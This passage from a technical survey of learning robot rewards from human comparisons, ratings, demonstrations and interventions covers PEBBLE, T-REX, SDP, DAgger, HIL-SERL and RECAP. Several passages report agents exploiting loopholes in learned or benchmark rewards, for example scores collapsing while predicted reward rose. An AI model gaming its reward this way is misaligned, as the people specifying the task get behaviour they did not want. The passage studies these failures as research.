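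Each answer applies to a whole segment, so training pushes the predicted reward for every step in that segment equally. The model can learn which steps mattered only from many segments. If the plug jams mainly in rejected segments but approaches the socket in both rejected and preferred ones, the predicted reward for jamming falls while the reward for approaching stays about the same. This model and loss are still standard, and *PrefO2O* (2026) uses both.

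For scalar ratings, the reward model learns by regression. If y is now the person's rating of a segment, the loss is

L = average of (y − Σr̂ over σ)²

A predicted sum of 2 for a segment rated 5 gives a loss of (5 − 2)² = 9. This loss treats the ratings as exact measurements, although people find it hard to use a scale consistently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore converts people's real-time ratings into preference pairs before training the reward model.

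### The zero point that comparisons leave open

Two reward functions that differ only by a constant c at every step cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons between segments of equal length. If both segments have k steps, the constant raises both sums by k·c, and the resulting factor exp(k·c) appears in every term of the Bradley–Terry formula and cancels. For example, with segments of 50 steps, adding 0.1 per step changes sums of 2 and 1 to 7 and 6, but the predicted preference for the first segment is still 73%.

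This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return then shifts by the same amount. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the shift can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. In the plug task, with a limit of 190 steps, a 0-or-1 reward and no discounting, an arm that inserts the plug at step 60 has a return of 1, and one that hovers until time runs out has a return of 0. With an extra 0.1 per step, the returns are 7 and 19, so hovering becomes the better policy. Subtracting 0.1 per step makes the agent hurry, but if dropping the plug also ends the episode, the agent may prefer to drop it at once.

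*Models of human preference* reports that this problem arose dramatically in its own experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length. It also describes another solution, treating the end of an episode as a state the agent never leaves, with a reward of 0 at every further step. Ratings do set the level of the rewards, because the rewards in a segment must add up to the rating, but that level depends on the scale. If the scale runs from 1 to 10, even the worst attempt has a positive total.

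### PEBBLE: reusing experience while the reward changes

The reward model changes whenever the person answers more questions, which causes trouble for off-policy algorithms because the rewards in their replay buffers come from older versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by training on-policy, but their agent had to discard its past experience and so needed a lot of practice. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a simple way to keep the buffer. Their method works as follows:

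1. The agent explores without a task. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state in the buffer, so it seeks out states unlike those it has seen.
2. A teacher compares pairs of segments from the agent's experience, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.
3. The program recalculates the reward of every transition in the buffer with the updated reward model.
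4. The agent practises with soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm used in RLPD, until the next round of questions. The loop then returns to step 2.

The exploration phase helps the teacher, because an agent that acts at random only twitches, and a person can hardly say which of two twitches is better. Relabelling stored transitions with the current reward model keeps the critic up to date. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 for resting the plug against the faceplate, and the teacher's later answers lower this to 0.1. Without relabelling, the critic would keep learning from thousands of stored transitions that still carry the 0.8.

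Most of the experiments used a simulated teacher that answered from the task's true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This version performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many comparisons as PEBBLE. PEBBLE also matched soft actor-critic on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. On the four-legged walking task, relabelling improved the results considerably, and exploration improved them further. Comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, probably because longer segments give more context.

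Lee and colleagues then acted as teachers themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per experiment. They used 50 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged one to wave a front leg. They used another 200 to correct a two-legged walker that had earned the maximum score under the benchmark's reward by hopping on one leg. These trials show that a person can specify behaviour for which no reward function exists, but the teachers knew the algorithm well and the new behaviours had no measured score.

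### Rankings, added noise and demonstrations

PEBBLE starts without recordings, but earlier researchers had found several ways to extract comparisons from imperfect ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used a set of poor recordings ranked from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, cuts clips from pairs of recordings, treats the clip from the higher-ranked recording as preferred, and trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. An agent then practises using the finished reward model. For most Atari games, 12 recordings provided 6,000 pairs of clips.

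The ranking lets the agent learn to do better than the recordings. Suppose a simulated runner covers 1, 2 and 3 metres in three recordings. A reward for forward speed explains this order, and it also gives a higher score to a 6-metre run that nobody has shown. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older way to infer a reward from demonstrations, usually looks for a reward under which the recordings seem nearly optimal, which limits the agent to the demonstrator's level. A reward of zero everywhere would meet this requirement for any recording, but it can't explain a ranking.

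T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled that recording's score in four. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0 while the best recording scored 13,235. These recordings came from partly trained agents and were ranked by true score. With recordings from human novices, T-REX beat the best person in three of five games. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated roughly 15% wrongly ordered pairs. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. The free constant may have contributed, because T-REX squeezed all rewards into the range from 0 to 1 before training the agent, so every extra step earned some reward.

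*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank the recordings. Its method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone act at random in a growing share of steps. The Atari experiments used shares of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 episodes at each level. D-REX ranks the episodes from least to most noisy and passes them to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was again Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. A reward of 1 for every step did at least as well as D-REX in Pong, but D-REX beat this survival bonus in the other Atari games.

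Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved a condition for outperforming the demonstrator. It holds when the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return exceeds

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward and ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step already adds 2 to the shortfall required. The guarantee is therefore easier to meet with a poor demonstrator, who leaves more room for improvement, provided that the reward model is equally accurate.

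*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) lists the limits of both methods. T-REX needs people to rank recordings. D-REX assumes that all demonstrations come from similar demonstrators and that more noise always means worse behaviour. The second assumption may not hold in the plug task, where a little random wiggling might free a jammed plug. Both methods also fix the reward model before practice begins, so its scores are unreliable when the agent reaches states that no recording covers.

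In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze a successful reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three of nine games, the agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. In their main method, the annotator keeps judging the agent's behaviour during training and can mark down such loopholes when they appear.

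That method pre-trains the policy on demonstrations with DQfD, described in the previous section, and then trains a reward model on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In one version, a program also pairs each early clip of the agent with a clip from a demonstration and labels the demonstration as better. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are hard to find, comparisons alone produced no progress.

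Poor demonstrations did harm in two games. In Enduro, the demonstrator played badly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the demonstrators never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, but the automatic labels still trained the reward model to score their play above the agent's. Such labels always rank the demonstration higher, so they become wrong once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. If demonstrations are reliably bad, researchers can instead assume that their steps deserve the lowest reward.

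### Labelling poor data with the lowest reward

Muslimani and Taylor built a method on this assumption, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It runs before the first question to a person and works with any algorithm that learns a reward model from human feedback:

1. A program labels every poor transition with r_min, the lowest reward possible in the task, for example 0. Nobody has to look at the transitions.
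2. The reward model trains on these labels with the squared-error loss until it predicts a low reward for such transitions.
3. The same transitions go into the agent's replay buffer. The agent then practises for 5,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the task, with rewards from the pre-trained model. Its new transitions go into the buffer and also into the separate pool from which the program will draw questions.
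4. The usual loop of questions, reward learning and practice begins.

The 50,000 random transitions that Muslimani and Taylor use would equal about 260 full-length attempts at the plug task, nearly all of them useless flailing. A reward model without pre-training starts with arbitrary scores for these movements, and only human answers can correct them. The person would use the first comparisons to teach the model that flailing is bad, which a model pre-trained with SDP already predicts.

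The third step matters for the same reason. The question pool is empty before the agent's practice begins, and the poor transitions never enter it. By the time the person sees the first clips, the agent's behaviour has changed. Muslimani and Taylor confirmed this by comparing the states it visited before and after the practice. The person's answers therefore cover behaviour that the automatic labels (pseudo-labels) don't.

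### When false labels are harmless

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had a small data set with rewards and a large one without. They gave every transition in the large set a reward of zero and trained on both. This often worked better than learning a reward model to fill in the missing labels. Their analysis explains why. In the bound on the learned policy's return, the bias from a state and action is proportional to

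(1 − f)·r(s,a)

where f is the share of its transitions that have correct labels and r is the true reward. If the true reward is zero, the label is correct and there is no bias, however many unlabelled transitions there are. Meanwhile, more data reduces the sampling error, which grows with the square of the effective task length 1/(1 − γ), whereas the bias grows only in proportion to that length. Large amounts of poor data are therefore most useful in long tasks. They can still hurt when the unlabelled set is too small for the gain in sampling error to outweigh the bias.

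Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If every step in a recording has a true reward of 0.02 but is labeled 0, the error in the recording's return is at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the true reward is 0.9 per step, the error can reach 90. Muslimani and Taylor found that the true rewards of their random transitions were close to zero in the simulated walking and running tasks.

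This error can also shrink over time. After pre-training, the reward model learns from human answers in the question pool, which doesn't contain the pseudo-labels, so these answers can override what it learned earlier. After each update, the model relabels the whole buffer, including the poor transitions. When Muslimani and Taylor instead kept the poor transitions' labels at zero throughout training, performance was worse.

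SDP does not work with good transitions. It failed in a simulated running task when Muslimani and Taylor replaced the random data with transitions from a fully trained agent, because the pseudo-labels trained the reward model to give fast running no reward. An agent trained with this model has no incentive to run, so the first clips may not show the behaviour the person would need to praise.

Recordings of failed attempts can include some good steps. Under a 0-or-1 reward, zero is still the correct label for every step. But a person who compares short clips will prefer good alignment to flailing, even if neither clip shows an insertion. The reward model must then score alignment higher, so the person has to use comparisons to undo what the model learned in pre-training. SDP therefore suits recordings that are bad at every step better than recordings that only end badly. Since the true reward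 is unknown, users can't directly check whether every step is bad and must choose a source that is very likely to be bad throughout, such as a random policy.

The pseudo-labels also set the zero point of the reward, which comparisons alone can't determine. Pre-training fixes the reward for flailing at r_min, and the comparisons then place other behaviour relative to one another. The zero point may still drift later, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the comparison loss. Even if it stays fixed, it may be wrong for the task. If flailing gets 0 and hovering near the socket gets 0.1, an agent whose episodes end on success can again earn more by hovering than by succeeding. The benchmark tasks used to test SDP run for a fixed number of steps, so we can't tell from the results whether setting the zero point this way helps or hurts in tasks that end early.

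### Results with simulated teachers

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and to three algorithms built on it. RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where several reward models disagree. SURF uses the reward model's confident predictions as extra training labels. MRN adjusts the reward model based on how well the critic performs on the comparison data. In four of the nine tasks, simulated bodies move or balance, and in the other five, a simulated arm handles objects. Each algorithm ran five times per task, with and without SDP. The versions without SDP also received the poor data, so SDP's advantage comes from how it labels and uses the data rather than from having more of it.

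SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed (measured as the area under the learning curve) in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and made no significant difference in the other 13. For PEBBLE, the table shows the average final return on the first four tasks and the average success rate, in per cent, on the rest.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | Significant gain in |
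|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 | both measures |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | both measures |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 | speed only |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | both measures |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10 | 66 | both measures |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42 | 80 | speed only |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38 | 80 | both measures |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4 | 36 | final result only |
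| Window-open | 200 | 34 | 54 | neither |

The finding that SDP never did significant harm is weaker than it sounds. The reported p-values exceed 0.5 where SDP did worse, so these appear to be one-sided tests for improvement, which can't detect harm. SDP lowered the average in a few cases, such as with RUNE on the door-locking task, where success fell from 62% to 40%. None of these declines would be significant in a test for harm, but with only five runs each, such a test would detect only large effects.

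When the teacher gave ratings instead of comparisons, an agent using SDP performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward after as few as 60 ratings. Muslimani and Taylor tested this on three tasks with a version of PEBBLE that uses the squared-error loss. In Walker-walk, the final return was 931 with SDP and 363 without it. The teacher in these experiments was a program that reported the exact sum of true rewards over each 50-step segment. No person can give ratings this exact, so 60 ratings is better treated as a lower limit on human effort than as a forecast.

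The poor data can also come from another task. To test this, Muslimani and Taylor trained agents on a related task until they reached about 15–20% of a fully trained agent's score. They did not use random behaviour because a robot acting at random moves the same way whatever its task. They used data from standing to help learn walking, from walking to help learn running, and from opening a drawer to help learn opening a door. In all three cases, SDP performed about as well as it did with poor data from the target task. This suggests that the method tolerates some competent steps in the data, although the experiments did not test the wide range of skill between these weak agents and the expert whose data made SDP fail.

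### What each part contributes

Muslimani and Taylor removed or replaced parts of SDP, mostly in Walker-walk. Using only the reward model's pre-training or only the agent's practice phase did worse than the full method. Just adding zero-labelled data to the buffer, as Yu and colleagues do in offline learning, gave PEBBLE a final return of 104, compared with 174 for PEBBLE alone and 490 for PEBBLE with SDP. This makes sense because offline learning has true rewards for part of the data, whereas here the reward model also has to learn that the transitions are poor, or the first relabelling will replace the zeros with arbitrary scores.

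Other tests examined whether the benefit depends on real transitions. Setting all initial network weights to zero also makes the reward model output zero, but it made learning much worse. Training the model to output zero on random numbers instead of real transitions also did worse than SDP. The benefit therefore comes from the information that these particular states and actions are bad, not from a low starting value alone.

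The algorithm performed better with SDP than without it at 60, 100 and 200 ratings. Of the three amounts of poor data tested, 5,000 transitions gave the worst results. Performance with 15,000 or 50,000 was comparable or better, which suggests that more poor data can help. For a simulated robot, even the largest amount takes little effort to collect. On a real arm, 50,000 random movements could cause damage, and someone might have to supervise them.

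### Results with human teachers

A simulated teacher never gets tired or misunderstands the task, so Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people. Seven taught an agent to swing up a pendulum, using 40 comparisons per run, and twelve taught one to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, using 48. Three people did both tasks. Participants watched two-second clips, could replay them as often as they liked, and could rate the two clips in a pair as equal. A session for one task took 1 to 1.5 hours.

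SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks in final performance or speed of learning. On the cart task, it did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher, which supports the larger set of simulated results. But both tasks were chosen because they need few comparisons, and participants had written instructions to help them judge, such as to prefer the clip where the pole swings higher and to mark down rapid full circles. Twelve of the 16 participants worked in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age, education or computing background, but with so few people the study could have detected only very large ones.

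Each participant taught one run with SDP and one with PEBBLE, so the comparison was within-subjects. The paper calls it between-subjects, which normally means that each participant experiences only one of the methods. An advantage of the within-subjects design is that differences between people affect both methods. However, the order of the runs matters, because a person may judge better in the second run after practising in the first, or worse because of fatigue. The two results from one person are also related, so a test that treats them as independent doesn't make full use of the design.

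Many papers lack even a small study of this kind. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that 22 had tested their methods on people other than the authors. They did not count PEBBLE among the 22.

Researchers have since found other uses for data without labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a few human comparisons and infers the answers for other pairs of clips from their similarity in a pretrained video model. The method worked in simulation and on real robot tasks, but any bias in the video model can carry over to the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) first learns a compact description of behaviour from recordings without rewards, so it needs fewer comparisons afterwards. By contrast,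 *UBP2* (2026) uses no earlier recordings or pretrained models and relies on the agent's own exploration to find behaviour worth asking about. This makes it easier to tell how much of the learning comes from the human answers, since no other data contributes to the reward.

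## Taking over from the agent during training

An operator who intervenes can correct the agent while an attempt is going wrong, whereas someone who compares or rates clips judges the attempt after it is over. The correction shows what to do in a situation the agent got into by itself. Demonstrations rarely cover such situations, because a skilled operator seldom gets into them.

### How copying errors compound

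Suppose every demonstration brings the plug to the socket along nearly the same line, and a small error by the cloned policy leaves the plug 3 mm to the left of that line. No demonstration covers this position, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may move the plug further away. The policy was trained on states the demonstrator reached, but its own actions can lead it to different ones.

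To see how much this can cost, take an episode of H steps in which every step on course earns a reward of 1, without discounting. In states that the demonstrations cover, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at step t costs the reward for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all steps gives

expected loss ≤ ε·(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε·H·(H + 1)/2

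With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most about 5 in a 100-step episode and about 20 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains the policy on the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the method (the conference version dates from 2011). It repeats three steps:

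1. The current policy controls the agent.
2. An expert labels every state the agent reached with the action they would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all earlier data and retrains the policy on the whole set.

The error rate ε now applies to the policy's own states, which allows a different calculation. Imagine that the expert takes over immediately after one wrong action. The loss from that action is the difference between two Q-values, one for the expert's action and one for the wrong action, where both assume that the expert continues. The policy's total loss is the sum of these differences over the states it visits. If none of them exceeds μ, then

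expected loss ≤ ε·μ·H

With μ = 2, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200, so it grows only in proportion to the episode's length. This improvement depends on mistakes being easy to repair. If one mistake ruins the whole episode, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again.

Each round of DAgger changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so a low error on the existing data doesn't guarantee a low error in the next round. Ross and colleagues solve this with "no-regret" learning, where the average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the trained policies must then have about that loss on the states it visits.

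### Longer recordings also contain more data

The quadratic bound keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic for the usual form of cloning, which maximises the average of log π(a|s). A 200-step recording contains twice as many examples as a 100-step one, and all of them train the same weights if the same network chooses the action at every step.

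Foster and colleagues therefore bound the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode, instead of the error per step. Until their first disagreement, the clone and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state go through the same states. The probability of a disagreement is thus the same whichever of them is in control, and the switch from the demonstrator's states to the clone's costs nothing extra. With n recordings, a set Π of candidate policies and a highest possible return R, the result is

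loss ≤ 8·R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals H and the loss grows linearly. If the only reward is 1 for success, the loss doesn't grow with length at all. In the example above, moving from 100-step to 200-step recordings would halve ε to 0.0005, and the loss would rise from 5 to 10 instead of 20.

They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this growth rate for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow significantly with episode length. It did grow in a task where the policy had to close brackets in the correct order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

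These guarantees depend on conditions that human operators may not meet. One is that some candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly. In the experiments, the demonstrators were neural networks and the clones had the same architecture. If the best candidate still errs at a rate ε, the loss can again reach the order of R·H·ε. Another condition is that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Otherwise, the loss falls only as 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can grow with H² when every step carries a reward. Interaction doesn't generally remove this problem either.

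Given this result, a task's length alone is not enough reason to prefer DAgger. Foster and colleagues give other reasons. For example, the expert's early behaviour may be hard to copy, but mistakes in it may be easy to correct later. Cloning has to learn the hard behaviour, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction from a few episodes. They describe their example as somewhat contrived. Both analyses measure the policy against the demonstrator, so neither explains how an agent could do better than the person who trains it.

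### From labelling every state to taking control

DAgger's second step is awkward for people because, if the expert labels states while the policy is driving, turning the wheel has no effect on the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that this can be unsafe and probably lowers the quality of the labels, because the expert feels the car's lack of response as a lag in the steering. A driver who sees no reaction tends to turn further, and the policy then learns to oversteer. The expert also spends time labelling states that neither they nor a competent policy would visit.

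In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take over and then has full control until they hand it back. Only the person's actions enter the training set. The method also learns a safety threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which predicts where the trained policy will perform well or badly. Kelly and colleagues report better results than with DAgger or behavioral cloning on a simulated and a real driving task.

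The person now labels far fewer states, but the policy learns only how to recover from mistakes. Nothing in its training favours avoiding them, so a driving policy could copy the person's recovery from a skid perfectly and still skid at every corner.

### What the moments without intervention reveal

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) also use the steps that HG-DAgger discards. They assume that a person lets the agent carry on as long as its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), treats the agent's steps up to shortly before the intervention as good enough, its last steps before the intervention as bad, and the person's own actions as better than the alternatives.

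The longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), gives a loss for each group. Q(s,a) here is a cost, so lower is better. It doesn't estimate a return, and a threshold B separates good enough from bad:

good enough: max(0, Q(s,a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − Q(s,a))

person's action: the sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′))

The policy always takes the action with the lowest cost. Suppose the threshold B is 0, and just before the person takes over, the agent steers towards a wall, an action whose current cost is −0.2. The loss is 0.2, so training raises the cost until it reaches the threshold. The first two losses need only the time of the intervention, so an agent can learn from an emergency stop button alone.

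The main test used a car at one-tenth scale that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The program counted the last 15 steps before each intervention, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. In a sharp right turn, a policy cloned from 1,680 steps of human driving still collided. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 223 human steps out of 560 in total. EIL needed more, 311 out of 1,120, but drove more smoothly. Its final policy had a jerkiness of 0.0135, against 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger weaved because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. In simulation, EIL made smaller errors than HG-DAgger for the same number of human steps.

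Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over. Intervening too early kept the agent from making mistakes it could have learned from, while intervening too late gave it hardly any corrections.

### HIL-SERL: corrections as experience

EIL learns to be good enough that nobody intervenes, and HG-DAgger learns to act like the person. Neither has a reason to become faster or more reliable than that. HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, adds a task reward and treats the corrections as transitions for an off-policy algorithm. It works as follows:

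1. The operator steers the arm to collect examples for the success classifier, which provides the 0-or-1 reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the demonstration buffer.
3. The arm practises with its current policy. The operator watches and takes over when the arm is heading for a state it can't recover from or has been stuck for a while.
4. The operator's transitions go into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer for practice. The agent's own transitions go only into the practice buffer.
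5. Meanwhile, a separate process draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the critic and policy with RLPD, and regularly sends the new policy to the arm.

Storing corrections twice gives them more influence on training. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 transitions from demonstrations and 1,000 from corrections, and the practice buffer holds 10,000 transitions, including the same 1,000. If half of each batch comes from each buffer, corrections make up a third of the demonstration half and a tenth of the practice half, or about 22% of the batch. If they were only in the practice buffer, they would make up 5%, and this share would shrink as practice continued.

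The critic estimates the value of a correction, and the policy moves towards whichever action has the highest estimated value, so it doesn't have to copy the correction. The agent's steps before the intervention are also useful, because the critic learns from them which actions made the intervention necessary.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on. They don't explain how the inflation happens, but the update rule suggests a mechanism. Suppose the agent jams the plug, and the operator takes over for 30 steps and inserts it. With γ = 0.97, the reward at the end gives the jammed position a value of 0.97²⁹ = 0.41. If the agent alone would succeed from there only one time in ten, also in 30 steps, the correct value is 0.04. The critic should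 reach the correct value by evaluating the agent's own actions, but early in training it has seen few of them in that position, and its estimates for them are close to those it has learned for the operator's actions. The high estimate then spreads back to the actions that jammed the plug.

A short correction avoids this. If the operator only frees the plug and hands back control, the agent has to finish the attempt, and the critic learns from any failures. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster with specific corrections and free exploration in between. They also say that their own interventions were long at first and became shorter as the policy improved, so their warning is against habitually long interventions.

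### Results on twelve tasks

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of the tasks below. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained imitation policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. For the last two tasks, where taking over is impractical, they instead used plain behavior cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | Imitation time (s) | HIL-SERL time (s) |
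|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive installation | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB connector, grasp and insert | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
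| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

On average, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds, while HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds. Most tasks needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt task needed 6 hours. After a perfect score in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

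HIL-SERL is faster because discounting favors finishing early, an incentive that an imitation policy lacks. The intervention rate, here the share of time steps in an episode when the operator was in control, fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. The two methods had similar human input, but HIL-SERL also had the success classifier, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of adding a reward and using corrections differently.

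In the memory card task, Luo and colleagues tracked where the arm went during training. With HIL-SERL, its positions gradually formed a funnel from the starting points to the slot, while with HG-DAgger they remained more scattered. Inside the HIL-SERL funnel, small changes to the action changed the critic's value estimate a lot, so the critic had learned which movements mattered. The trained HIL-SERL policies also coped with disturbances, for example by grasping a part again after someone forced the gripper open.

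### What the corrections contribute

For three tasks, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested other ways of using demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent. Every method in the table that learns from demonstrations without corrections had 200 demonstrations, about ten times as many as HIL-SERL.

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy (imitation) | 27 | 18 | 56 |
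| DAPG (keeps the policy close to the demonstrations) | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Residual RL (learns adjustments to a cloned policy) | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| IBRL (combines a cloned and a learned policy) | 75 | 0 | 95 |
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations but no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent needed corrections to succeed at the dashboard task, and without them even 200 demonstrations produced no success. Corrections roughly doubled the success rate for the memory card. They were unnecessary in the flipping task, and Luo and colleagues used only 30 demonstrations and no corrections in the Jenga task. Both tasks consist mainly of a quick movement that the agent can practise many times and that nobody could correct halfway through. Corrections therefore seem to help most when the agent must keep reacting to contact and can get stuck in many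 different ways.

The residual method, IBRL and DAPG all depend on a cloned policy or stay close to the demonstrations, and they did badly where cloning did. HIL-SERL uses demonstrations only as data, so its policy can depart from them.

Researchers were still using human interventions in 2026. Liu and colleagues' plug-inserting arm needed them, and *Force-Aware Residual DAgger* builds on DAgger for precision insertion.

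### RECAP: corrections for a large pretrained policy

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task, and Luo and colleagues were unsure whether it would work for much longer tasks. In *π*0.6* (November 2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented RECAP, a method for policies already trained on many tasks. It starts from a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and improves it on jobs with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

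In each round, robots attempt the task, an operator intervenes in some attempts, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. The reward is −1 at every step except the last, where it is 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. In a successful attempt, the return is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction.

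The value function outputs a probability distribution over returns. The program scales returns to lie between −1 and 0 and divides this range into 201 bins, and the network assigns a probability to each bin. Training uses cross-entropy, as in classification. If a half-folded shirt has a 60% chance of a return of −0.2 and a 40% chance of −0.8, the network can represent both outcomes, and the estimated value is their weighted average, −0.44.

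The advantage compares the prediction at one moment with what happened over the next 50 steps:

A = r(t) + … + r(t+49) + V(s(t+50)) − V(s(t))

Suppose the value function, before scaling, predicts 1,000 remaining steps at time t and 900 at t + 50. Then A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, so the robot has made 50 steps more progress than expected. If the second prediction is 980 instead, A is −30.

RECAP then turns this number into a text input for the policy, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. In later rounds, the threshold usually marks about 40% of the robot's own behaviour as positive. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, and RECAP sets the input to positive when the robot is working. In the earlier example with a slow and a fast route, a threshold of zero would mark only the fast route as positive. A policy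 that had learned the distinction perfectly would always take the fast route when given the positive input, even though 70% of its data shows the slow one.

This differs from AWAC, which gives little weight to low-advantage actions, so the policy learns little from them. Amin and colleagues tested a closely related method, advantage-weighted regression, on the same laundry data. It reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was slower than RECAP's and completed far fewer items per hour.

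Corrections count as positive whatever the value function predicts. This assumes the operator's actions are good, an assumption the next section examines. The value function also learns from the outcomes of attempts an operator rescued, so it could overestimate the value of states before an intervention in the same way as HIL-SERL's critic. Amin and colleagues don't report testing this.

### How much RECAP gained, and from what

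Amin and colleagues measure throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

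The tasks used very different amounts of correction:

| Task | Attempts without intervention | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | none | throughput up 50% |
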